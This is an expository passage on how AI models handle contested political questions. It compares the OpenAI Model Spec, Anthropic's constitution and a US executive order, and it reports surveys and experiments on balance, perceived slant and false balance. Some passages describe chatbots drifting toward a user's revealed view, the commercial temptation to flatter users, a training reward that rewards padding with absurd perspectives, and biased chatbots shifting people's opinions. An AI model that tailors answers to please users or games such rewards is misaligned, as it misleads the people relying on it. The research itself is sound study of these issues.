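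OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times and published a new version on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the objective default remains, and that a model should not adopt a perspective merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it. This limit matters more now because OpenAI has also added guidance on using memories and past conversations to understand what people want. For example, a model might remember that a user likes short answers, but it should not slant an answer about taxes to fit their apparent politics. Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same distinction between explicit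 and implicit overrides.

Developers can change the default without the user knowing. In one example from the October 2025 version, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model answers no and argues against it. This is a steerable response for the developer, but the user sees a single answer to a contested question. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction but generally allows it. It is stricter about ChatGPT, where third-party customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions.

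### Acceptance and evidence

On topics with several perspectives, OpenAI asks the model to give the strongest arguments for each position and to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". The second instruction is easy to follow when the most popular view is also the best supported.

The two measures can conflict. Suppose 60% of a town's residents believe a new bypass will permanently reduce traffic, but the evidence is nine to one against them. In a 300-word reply, the majority's view would get 180 words if the model allocated space by acceptance and 30 if it did so by evidence. The rule doesn't require the model to average the two, and the average of 105 words would reflect neither public opinion nor the research.

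Acceptance also depends on whose opinions are counted. The death penalty has far more support in some countries than in others, and OpenAI does not name a reference population for this rule. The amount of space a model gives the same argument could therefore vary depending on whether it considers opinion in the user's country, across the whole world or among the relevant experts.

When a disagreement is purely about values, there is little evidence to weigh, so the space each view gets would depend almost entirely on how widely it is accepted. Read literally, the proportionality rule would give most of the space to the majority's view. OpenAI's own tax example doesn't do this. The approved reply has 54 words for higher taxes and 64 against, although US polls have usually found a majority in favour of taxing the rich more. A roughly equal split seems sensible to me on a question like this,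 because an undecided reader needs to understand the reasons on both sides, but it is hard to derive from the rule.

Wikipedia has a similar rule for its articles, but it considers how prominent a view is in reliable sources, not how common it is among the general public. OpenAI gives priority to views that reliable sources support, but it could go further and judge factual claims on evidence alone.

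OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that on topics with competing political, cultural or ideological viewpoints, the aim is to help users explore several perspectives instead of offering a single answer. Global warming is politically disputed in some countries, so this could be read as asking for several perspectives on whether the climate is warming. The Model Spec's rule for factual questions, however, would require a plain yes.

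In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people on how its models should behave and found that their views largely agreed with the rules in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that it made several improvements in September 2025 based on public input. The survey is some evidence that people find the rules acceptable. It is weaker evidence that the rules sort questions correctly, since people who share a misconception might well approve of a reply that presents it as one reasonable view among several.

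### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It puts more emphasis than the Model Spec on explaining the reasons for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve people with very different views, and wants it to show the same "professional reticence" on political and moral disagreements. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues.

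Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to defining a contested question. It reserves reticence mainly for questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if this is unwelcome to some people. Anthropic also warns against false balance.

This is close to Dearden's epistemic criterion. The word "informed" means that a belief such as the one linking vaccines to autism does not become reasonable just by being popular. It also invites Bertucio's objection, since someone has to decide who is reasonable and informed.

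The companies differ on what a model should say about its own opinions. In one of OpenAI's approved replies to the question about affirmative action, the model begins by denying that it has opinions. Anthropic allows Claude to decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. The user may get the same balanced account of the arguments in both cases, but a user who is told that the model has no opinions might be less alert to bias in how it presents those arguments.

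Anthropic also wants Claude to argue for positions it does not hold, in terms that their supporters would recognise and endorse. It does not count persuasive writing or role-play as lying if the user has set up the exercise. The test of recognition is more demanding than anything in OpenAI's three-storey example, because an argument for height limits could be fluent and one-sided and still miss what its supporters care about. (Anthropic tests for political even-handedness with pairs of opposing prompts, and OpenAI has its own political bias evaluation.)

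### US federal requirements

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two principles for the large language models federal agencies buy.

The first, truth-seeking, applies when a user wants factual information or analysis. The model must be truthful, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. That would mean giving a single answer to a settled question and a range of estimates where the evidence is unclear.

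The second is ideological neutrality. Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas"; the order's main example is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. These are mostly restrictions and do not require an Overton response. A model that refused to discuss taxes could arguably satisfy this principle, though it would be useless to someone who wanted to understand the debate.

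The order's condition about what users can see is stricter than OpenAI's rule for developers. A company that sold an agency a chatbot with hidden instructions to oppose affirmative action would probably violate the order, even though OpenAI's general rules would allow the instructions.

The order and the Model Spec do agree on one unusual moral question. The order lists, as an example of bias, a model that told a user not to misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. In the Model Spec's example, a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and demands a one-word answer. OpenAI approves only "Yes", and rejects both "No" and a discussion of how complex the question is.

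Other topics fall under both of the order's principles. The order's description of DEI includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism, but some claims about racial bias are factual. For example, researchers have sent employers matching CVs under different names to test whether applicants with typically Black names get fewer replies. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to report the results accurately, but people disagree about what the government should do about them. A vendor worried about losing its contract might hedge on both the results and the policy question, which would be false balance on the results.

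In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued guidance that relies largely on disclosure. Agencies should obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy and documentation about the model, and users need a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for more detail, such as the results of bias tests. They can use these materials to investigate a complaint, but the guidance doesn't provide a method for deciding whether a disputed answer was about facts or ideology.

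### Common ground and gaps

OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government all want plain answers to factual questions when the evidence is clear, and all let users request a particular viewpoint. They differ most on how to recognise a contested question. OpenAI refers to both acceptance and evidence, Anthropic refers to disagreement among informed people, and the executive order has no general test.

None of the published rules sets out a procedure for mixed questions, which involve both evidence and values. OpenAI lists "Should euthanasia be legal?" as a moral question, but the answer depends partly on how well safeguards work in countries where euthanasia is already legal. A model that only described the different perspectives might report that opponents fear pressure on vulnerable patients, without mentioning what researchers have found about that pressure. Anthropic's approach is easier to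 apply to each part of a question separately, because Claude can state the evidence plainly while staying reticent about values in the same reply.

In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. A user might ask, "Since vaccines cause autism, should schools stop requiring them?" A good reply would correct the premise and then explain the disagreement over compulsory vaccination.

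There is also little guidance on distributional responses. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how different groups of students score on the SAT, a US college admissions test, and the model looks up the published averages. The model is reporting data about a population rather than simulating one. In another example, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the model flips an imaginary coin, which doesn't show the user how opinion is distributed.

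A researcher who wanted a thousand simulated survey answers would have to rely on the role-play rule or explicitly override the objective default. Either approach would presumably let a simulated respondent say that the Earth is flat, but the rules don't specify how many of the thousand should say so.

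## Surveys of how people rate answers to contested political questions

OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to set out several views when a political question depends on values. This could annoy users on both sides, because people with strong opinions tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In September 2025, Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* still left the question of which versions of neutrality users value to future research. Surveys now partly answer it. People rate responses that argue for their own side highest, but they rate balanced ones nearly as high, and much higher than ones that argue for the other side.

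### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a test of neutrality called *maximum equal approval*. An answer to a controversial question is neutral if the same percentage of people on each side would say it fairly includes their view, and that percentage is as high as possible. The people who disagree about the question judge the answer, so nobody has to decide in advance what a neutral answer looks like.

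Stray rejects the simpler idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's mind, because good evidence sometimes should change people's minds. Developers could train for that idea by measuring how people intend to vote before and after a conversation and penalising any shift, but the model would then score best by hiding good evidence or arguing against it. Accuracy alone is not enough either, because a chatbot can deceive people with a selection of true facts.

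In 2026 Stray and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested maximum equal approval on 7,434 Americans and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. It covers 20 issues, including abortion, gun control, school vouchers and a carbon tax. For each issue the researchers collected ten questions, nearly all from Reddit, ranging from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. One question is how a $15 minimum wage benefits anyone.

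Five models gave their default answers to all 200 questions. One of them, GPT-5.4, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer. This made eight responses per question and 1,600 in total, each about 150 words long. For the balanced answer, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 its two one-sided answers and told it to shorten them to equal length, add an opening, and close with the trade-offs without taking a side. The balanced answer is an Overton response with a window of two positions. The one-sided answers present their arguments as facts without attributing them to supporters, so a reader sees a single answer to a contested question.

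Each participant took a position on four issues and rated one response on each issue by agreeing or disagreeing with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". Scores run from 0 for strong disagreement to 1 for strong agreement. With five evenly spaced options, "agree" is 0.75, so a score of 0.68 is an average rating slightly below "agree". Stray had first framed the test as the percentage of people who approve, which this score does not measure.

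The average approval scores across the 20 issues were:

| Response | People on the more conservative side | People on the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
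| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The first step in finding the response with maximum equal approval is to discard any response if another scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The remaining responses form the *Pareto frontier*. On these averages, Grok's default drops out because the balanced response scores higher with both sides. Gemini's drops out because the balanced response ties with it among liberals and beats it among conservatives, and Llama's loses to Claude's in the same way.

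Of the five responses left, the balanced one has the smallest gap between the sides, at 0.01. The gap is 0.06 for Claude's default, 0.12 for GPT's, and more than 0.25 for each one-sided response. Grok's gap is also only 0.01, but a small gap is no improvement if both sides like the response less, so responses off the frontier are removed before the gaps are compared.

The researchers did this calculation separately for each of the 20 issues. The balanced response was on the frontier for 17 issues and came closest to equal approval on 12. No other response came closest on more than three.

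The fairest comparison is between GPT's balanced and default responses, since the same model wrote both. Balancing the response raised approval by 0.08 among conservatives and lowered it by 0.03 among liberals. However, participants rated answers to other people's questions. Someone who wants help deciding how to vote might judge the same text differently.

### The cost of including the other side

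On each side, average approval was about 0.06 lower for a balanced response than for one that argued the reader's own side, a drop of roughly 8%. Agreement that the response was fair fell by 2% at most. Some people apparently thought the balanced response was fair but still preferred one that argued their side.

This makes flattery tempting for a company that knows its users. If readers are evenly divided and the chatbot can't identify each reader's side, a one-sided response gets average approval of about 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a balanced one. Agreeing with each reader gets higher approval than a balanced response if the chatbot predicts their side correctly more than about 78% of the time. Predictions based on party loyalty would be unreliable, since most participants took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others. But past conversations, if the chatbot has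 access to them, might often reveal a user's view on the issue itself.

Models already drift in this direction. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared chatbot answers with the range of claims people made in real online discussions, and found that the answers covered less of that range once the user had revealed a belief. OpenAI's rule against adopting a view merely because the user seems to want it would prevent this narrowing if models followed it. However, the PARETO averages suggest that users would often approve of a chatbot that broke the rule.

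On some issues, including both sides lowered approval much more. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. The balanced responses gave each side a paragraph of the same length, so the researchers attribute these drops to people's disapproval of including the other side at all. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may see the question as settled and a balanced reply as false balance. Their low rating is good evidence of how they see the question, but not evidence that they are right.

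The participants also explained their ratings in writing, and the researchers used an AI model to sort the comments that came with very low scores. About 10% of those on balanced responses complained of false both-sidesism. One person insisted that school vouchers had no second side to present. Only 4% of ratings of balanced responses were that low, so about one in 250 came with this complaint. More of the comments from people who disliked a balanced response (45%) complained that it was one-sided, which the hostile media effect would explain.

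The comments also suggest that the balanced responses offered too little evidence. Among people who liked what they read, 10% praised a default response for its evidence, but only 3% praised a balanced one for this. Those who liked a balanced response also mentioned real-world effects less often. A 150-word response has little room for evidence once it includes two cases, an opening and a closing. The reply OpenAI approves on taxing the wealthy also offers little evidence.

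PARETO's results are also relevant to OpenAI's rule about proportionate attention. Its balanced responses gave each side equal space regardless of popularity, and both sides accepted them. This shows that equal space works reasonably well on disputes about values, but not that it is better than proportional space, which PARETO did not test.

One objection is that treating both sides equally favours whoever already has more power. The Berkeley researchers reply that equal approval gives a small group as much influence over the answer as a large one, which often helps the weaker side. They also point out that people often disagree about which side is more powerful.

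### How many viewpoints a response covers

In PARETO, people choose between two positions, although many disputes have more. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let participants' opinions determine the number of positions. They recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were political and 45 were about personal values and everyday life, such as whether piracy is theft and whether children should look after elderly parents.

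Each participant dealt with three questions. For each one they wrote down their own view, rated how well responses from eight models represented it on a scale from 1 to 5, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, meaning "mostly represented". For a model M and a question x,

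coverage(M, x) = viewpoints covered ÷ viewpoints found,

and the model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a coverage of 0.33. About 61% of participants held the first, that the law should be stricter, and about 5% held the second, a mixed position. The other seven models covered none. PARETO also includes gun control, and on each of its 20 issues at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides.

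The two results are easier to reconcile on the same scale. A rating of 4 out of 5 corresponds to 0.75 in PARETO, so a response could score 0.69 with both sides in PARETO and still cover nobody by Poole-Dayan and colleagues' standard. They also asked a more demanding question, since a reader can approve of a response that only partly represents their view. The PARETO models were also newer, which may explain some of the difference.

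Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores averaged 0.39 out of a possible 1, ranging from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Most were too close together to rank with confidence. Choosing the best of the eight responses for every viewpoint would raise the score only to 0.69. The rankings also depended on the subject. For example, o4-mini did best on the political questions and was below average on the others.

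Coverage counts every viewpoint equally, so very different responses can get the same score. On climate policy, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each covered one of four viewpoints and scored 0.25. But about 80% of participants held the view that o4-mini covered, and about 5% held the one that Llama covered. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore also calculate a weighted score, which is the share of people whose viewpoint the response covers. On that measure, o4-mini scores 0.80 and Llama scores 0.05.

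Some of the viewpoints had almost no supporters. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only two of 13 viewpoints, but those two included 82% of the participants. About 60 people answered each question, so the other 11 viewpoints must have had roughly one supporter each. That is far less support than Sorensen and colleagues had in mind for a reasonable answer, yet a model would need to satisfy most of these individuals to get a high score.

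The low scores are therefore partly a result of how the researchers divided people into groups. The grouping doesn't fully explain them, though, because the weighted scores barely depend on the tiny groups and still averaged 0.48. A response that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52. DeepSeek V3 was the only model to score higher than that, by a small margin.

Surveys like this are expensive to repeat for every new model, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict people's ratings. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 from using the average of the person's other seven ratings. It was better at ranking models, with a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. But on the political questions it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.33, while people gave it 0.23. That difference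 of 0.10 is large compared with the 0.14 between the best and worst models in that test. Its scores for newer models, such as 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, could be wrong by a similar amount.

### Perceived political slant

A response can seem neutral without representing many views. To measure how neutral people find chatbots, political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed people pairs of anonymous chatbot answers and asked about the answers' political slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, covering 24 models and 30 political topics. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

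*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions. They saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. When asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba said that the US should abolish it, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people noticed which side it took.

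The researchers then told the models to be neutral. A Google model's answer on the death penalty included strong arguments from both sides and the fact that US states remain divided. People, especially Republicans, saw less slant in the neutral answers. People also rated these answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the models that wrote them. This agrees with PARETO's finding that most default answers please liberals more than conservatives and that balance narrows the gap.

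A chatbot told to be neutral does not always give an Overton response. Harrison notes that the neutral answers more often used words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance". A chatbot can use all these words without explaining why anyone supports or opposes the death penalty, and a reader might still see no slant in its answer.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with the slant ratings for seven models and 15 questions that appeared in both studies. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. For example, o4-mini had the highest coverage of the seven, but people had rated it among the most slanted models. A correlation of that size among seven models could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that developers have to choose between coverage and neutrality. It does suggest that they should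 not use one as a measure of the other.

### Rewarding every added view

Adding views to a response can also raise its OvertonScore while lowering its score on maximum equal approval. Suppose a developer adds a paragraph to the gun control response that covered two of six viewpoints, and the addition satisfies a third group, containing 3% of participants. Coverage rises from 0.33 to 0.50. Suppose also that the largest group's average rating falls from 4.8 to 4.1 because the new version is longer and says less about their reasons. That is still above 4, so coverage stays at 0.50. On PARETO's scale, their rating would fall from 0.95 to about 0.78, and the approval score would reflect that drop.

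Approval has the opposite weakness, because a response can leave out a third position without losing approval if neither main side cares about it. Somebody with mixed views on gun control has to choose a side in PARETO, and their disappointment at finding no middle position counts only as part of that side's average. A developer who wants both breadth and acceptance therefore needs both measures.

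The Fairness Doctrine, a former federal rule, required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and air contrasting opinions. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes critics' complaint that networks avoided contentious subjects for fear of having to give airtime to anyone who wanted it. A chatbot that had to include every view could similarly write replies too long to read, or refuse to discuss the subject.

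These choices matter more when developers use a measure to train a model. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to give several perspectives without being told to. Their data came from a collection of 218,000 social situations with machine-written, human-reviewed perspectives. They removed near-duplicates and made sure each situation had at least five distinct reference perspectives.

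In training, the model writes several responses to the same situation, each with a list of perspectives and a summary. A second program compares each listed perspective with the references and pairs them one to one, so that a model cannot get credit twice for rewording one idea. The reward for a response a is

R(a) = α₁ × coverage + α₂ × uniqueness + format,

where coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the response matches, uniqueness is the share of its own perspectives that are distinct from one another, and the format term is a small bonus for the right layout. The two α values set how much coverage and uniqueness count. Training makes the model more likely to produce responses that earn more than the average for their group.

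On an automatic test of how well responses match the references, a three-billion-parameter version of the Qwen2.5 model scored 46.7 after training. The untrained model scored 27.2 when told to give several perspectives and 16.6 when it was not. The trained model also scored 37.4% higher than GPT-OSS, which has about seven times as many parameters. So developers can train even a small model to produce Overton responses by default.

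However, the reward does not penalise a perspective that matches no reference. Suppose a situation has five references and a response lists four distinct perspectives, three of which match. Its coverage is 3/5 and its uniqueness is 4/4. If the model adds an absurd perspective that resembles none of the others, coverage stays at 3/5 and uniqueness becomes 5/5, so the reward does not fall. The fraction that Wu and Bodhwani call validity would drop from 3/4 to 3/5. Since an extra perspective might match a reference, training on this reward favours adding more perspectives.

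Fu and colleagues measured the gains with automatic scores, which don't show whether people would feel represented by the trained model or approve of it. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking automated judges against human ones, particularly for perspectives that may be unfamiliar to the automated judges. A sentence-matching program could give a response credit for a religious objection that believers would consider a caricature.

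### Approval and accuracy

Participants in these surveys rated how responses made them feel about their own views, and few of them could have checked the facts. According to Harrison, Hall accepts that people may see a wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted. He thinks some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant.

PARETO mostly avoids this problem because the researchers chose issues that depend on values. They asked whether people favour a tax on carbon emissions, not whether the climate is changing. If someone applied maximum equal approval to the question of whether vaccines cause autism, a plain "no" would probably please people who already agree and displease the others. Giving each side a paragraph might come closer to equal approval, but it would be false balance.

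The Berkeley researchers hope that approval will favour accuracy, because people will object when the other side's paragraph contains a misleading argument. This seems plausible for claims that opponents know how to challenge, but approval would not help with a mistake that both sides share or a true statement that one side firmly rejects. The researchers leave whether approval favours accuracy to future experiments. They also argue that most real controversies involve values at some point, if only because people trust different sources, but trusting a different source does not change the answer to the vaccine question.

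Their proposal for deciding which sides to include also depends on how many people hold each one. If a response has room for k positions, any like-minded group making up at least 1/k of the population would get one. With room for four positions, a quarter of the population would be enough. This answers Petrovic's question about how many dissenters make an issue controversial, but only once someone has chosen k. Like the behavioural criterion, it also handles popular false beliefs poorly.

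The choice of population also matters. All participants in PARETO, Poole-Dayan and colleagues' survey, and the slant study were in the United States, and some of PARETO's issues, such as the electoral college and the Second Amendment, are specific to that country. Americans are also used to seeing politics as a contest between two sides. In a country with six parties in parliament, a response with two equal paragraphs might leave most voters unrepresented and receive much lower approval scores.

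The PARETO researchers also identified the issues and the opposing positions from opinion polls before any model wrote a balanced response. A chatbot usually has only the user's message. In one of the mixed Reddit questions, someone asks whether a pollution tax wouldn't be the best way to limit climate change. GPT-5.4 could write a balanced reply because the researchers had told it there were two perspectives and supplied both.

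## Experiments on the harm of choosing the wrong form

A few participants in PARETO, the dataset behind *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), complained of false both-sidesism. Their complaints show that balanced responses annoyed some readers, but not whether such responses leave people with false beliefs. Testing that requires randomly assigning people different answers and comparing their beliefs afterwards. Researchers have mostly used news articles in such experiments on false balance and chatbots in those on overconfidence, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

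### Balanced news about global warming

Much of the research on false balance began with criticism of newspapers. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined how four leading US newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. In a random sample of 636 news articles, 340 discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming. Of these, 179 (53%) gave roughly equal attention to the idea that humans were contributing and the idea that natural fluctuations could explain all of it. Another 120 included both sides but emphasised the human contribution, which was the closest match to the science. The remaining articles either left the sceptics out (20) or favoured them (21).

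Boykoff and Boykoff also recorded whether articles balanced calls for immediate, mandatory action against calls for a cautious, voluntary approach. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that the study confuses scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. A newspaper that gave equal space to supporters and opponents of mandatory emissions cuts may have been covering a contested question well. But the objection does not affect the 53% figure, which concerns only the cause of the warming.

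Reporters still sometimes write this way. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, an April 2026 review, finds that journalists covering a US announcement in September 2025 presented the president's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. But counting articles does not measure what readers concluded from them.

### What readers conclude from two sides

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one gave only those against, one gave only those for, and one was about something else. People who read the article with both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism. They were also more likely to think that experts were divided, and this belief seemed to explain their lower certainty.

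*The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), a companion experiment with 320 undergraduates, used the same four kinds of article. Students who read the balanced article were less likely to say they would have their future children vaccinated. Stating an intention is very different from making an actual decision about a child, but the result suggests that the harm can extend beyond what people think about experts.

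Readers might be able to correct for false balance if they knew exactly how many experts were on each side. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested this with 393 Americans. Each saw a statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read two short comments, one from an economist on each side.

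One statement was that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars. On the panel, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed. On high-consensus statements like this one, people who read the two comments still perceived less agreement than people who saw only the percentages, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The effect on perceived agreement was small (partial η² = 0.028, or about 3% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained).

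The comments made little difference when the economists were divided, as they were on whether a higher minimum wage makes it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Presenting two sides therefore seems to distort people's picture of expert opinion mainly on questions that experts have largely settled.

Koehler had earlier run three similar experiments with film reviews, with 184, 275 and 281 participants after exclusions. Participants saw how many critics had liked each film and estimated its overall score. Reading the most positive and most negative reviews made them worse at telling films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. The effect sizes (d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation) were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. The largest came from the experiment that made people rate each review excerpt, and so presumably read it properly.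 In that experiment, people who saw the opposing reviews gave good films an average estimate of 84.0 out of 100, compared with 88.9 from people who did not. People who ask a chatbot a question probably read the reply with some care, so the largest effect may be the best guide.

These experiments were mainly about what people think experts believe, which can change while people's own views stay the same. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, gave some of their 714 American participants a mock news article in which contrarian scientists disputed the mainstream view of global warming. Those participants estimated scientific agreement at 63.5% on average, compared with 68.9% in a control group that did not read it (d ≈ 0.24). Both averages were far below the actual figure of about 97%. The article had no statistically significant effect on whether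 people accepted that humans are warming the climate, or on their support for climate policies.

A text can also cast doubt on a settled question without quoting two sides. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced a statement on its website that vaccines do not cause autism with one saying that studies had not ruled out a link. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports an experiment in which Robert Böhm and other researchers showed the old text, the new text or neither to 2,989 American adults. Those who read the new text judged vaccines to be riskier and trusted the CDC less, whatever their politics. They were also less willing to be vaccinated, according to the University of Copenhagen (2026), where one of the researchers works. The new text also claimed that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, so the experiment tested more than a hedge. The earlier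 studies did not measure this loss of trust, and people might also trust a chatbot less if it hedged on settled questions.

None of these experiments used a chatbot. Unlike a newspaper reader, a chatbot user can ask which side is right. This might limit the harm, but it might not help people who take a balanced reply at face value and leave. The shortage of evidence would matter less if chatbots rarely made this mistake, and *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that it was not the main way models fail when users are sceptical of settled science.

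### Stating the weight of evidence

Reporters who want to include a minority view can say how much support it has, and a chatbot could do the same. The experiments found different results on how well this works, partly because they tested different ways of doing it.

The most encouraging results come from *When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021). In three experiments, people who heard or read claims such as "climate change is not a problem" perceived less agreement among experts. This happened even when a climate scientist's view accompanied the claim, and whether or not the person making the claim had any expertise. But people who then read a statement about the broader expert consensus showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs became more accurate than before. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), the researchers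 see such statements as a way to let fringe voices be heard without making a consensus look controversial.

Cook and colleagues had participants read the statement that 97% of climate scientists agree before they read the falsely balanced article. These participants estimated the agreement at 86.1%, much higher than the control group's 68.9%, so the statement more than made up for the article. The article may still have lowered their estimates, however. No group read the statement without the article, and such a group might have given an even higher figure.

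A consensus statement can help by itself. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, 163 people who read about the medical consensus averaged 2.15 for belief in a link between vaccines and autism, compared with 3.07 for 43 people who did not.

Koehler's participants also saw the weight of evidence, as exact percentages, and the two comments still misled them. This may be because a table of numbers is less vivid than a person giving an opinion, and because readers have to work out what the numbers imply, while a sentence such as "nearly all economists accept this" states it directly. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) reports a result between the other two, that describing the weight of evidence reduces some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

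Showing the imbalance without explaining it seems to work badly. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments with 887 people in total, mostly German students. Participants learned about a fictional disease and its vaccine, then watched a mock television debate. In some versions three scientific advocates faced three vaccine deniers, and in others five advocates faced one denier. Overall, the researchers found no evidence that outnumbering the deniers reduced the damage to people's attitudes or their willingness to be vaccinated.

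Two other measures helped protect people's confidence in the vaccine. Warning them about false balance before the debate had a small effect (partial η² = 0.027 in the second experiment and 0.022 in the third). Having an advocate rebut the denier's arguments had a much larger effect (0.108 and 0.154).

These results bear on OpenAI's rule that a model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. Schmid and colleagues' viewers did not seem to treat the number of speakers as a measure of the evidence, and readers might not treat the number of words that way either. The study did not test the rule, because the five advocates made no more arguments than the three did. A chatbot that mentions a false belief would do better to say that the belief is false and explain why. Tillson recommends this form, a single answer that includes a rebuttal, to teachers whose pupils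 already believe something untrue.

### One-sided answers to contested questions

Research on overconfidence started soon after ChatGPT's release. In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people ChatGPT's advice on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice had supported different answers on different occasions, and people's judgements tended to follow whichever answer they saw. That year, Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The writers' own opinions moved towards that side.

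In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe the evidence on writing suggestions as mixed and test conversations instead. They gave each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a version of GPT-3.5 with liberal, conservative or neutral instructions, without mentioning that it might be biased. The neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a political test, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none.

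In one task, participants discussed two obscure topics with the chatbot, one that conservatives tend to support and one that liberals tend to support. The conservative topics included covenant marriage, which is harder to leave than a standard marriage. On these topics, Democrats' odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one (the coefficient was 0.98, and e^0.98 ≈ 2.7). On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot multiplied those odds by about four among members of both parties.

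In the other task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. People who noticed the bias were swayed about as much as people who did not.

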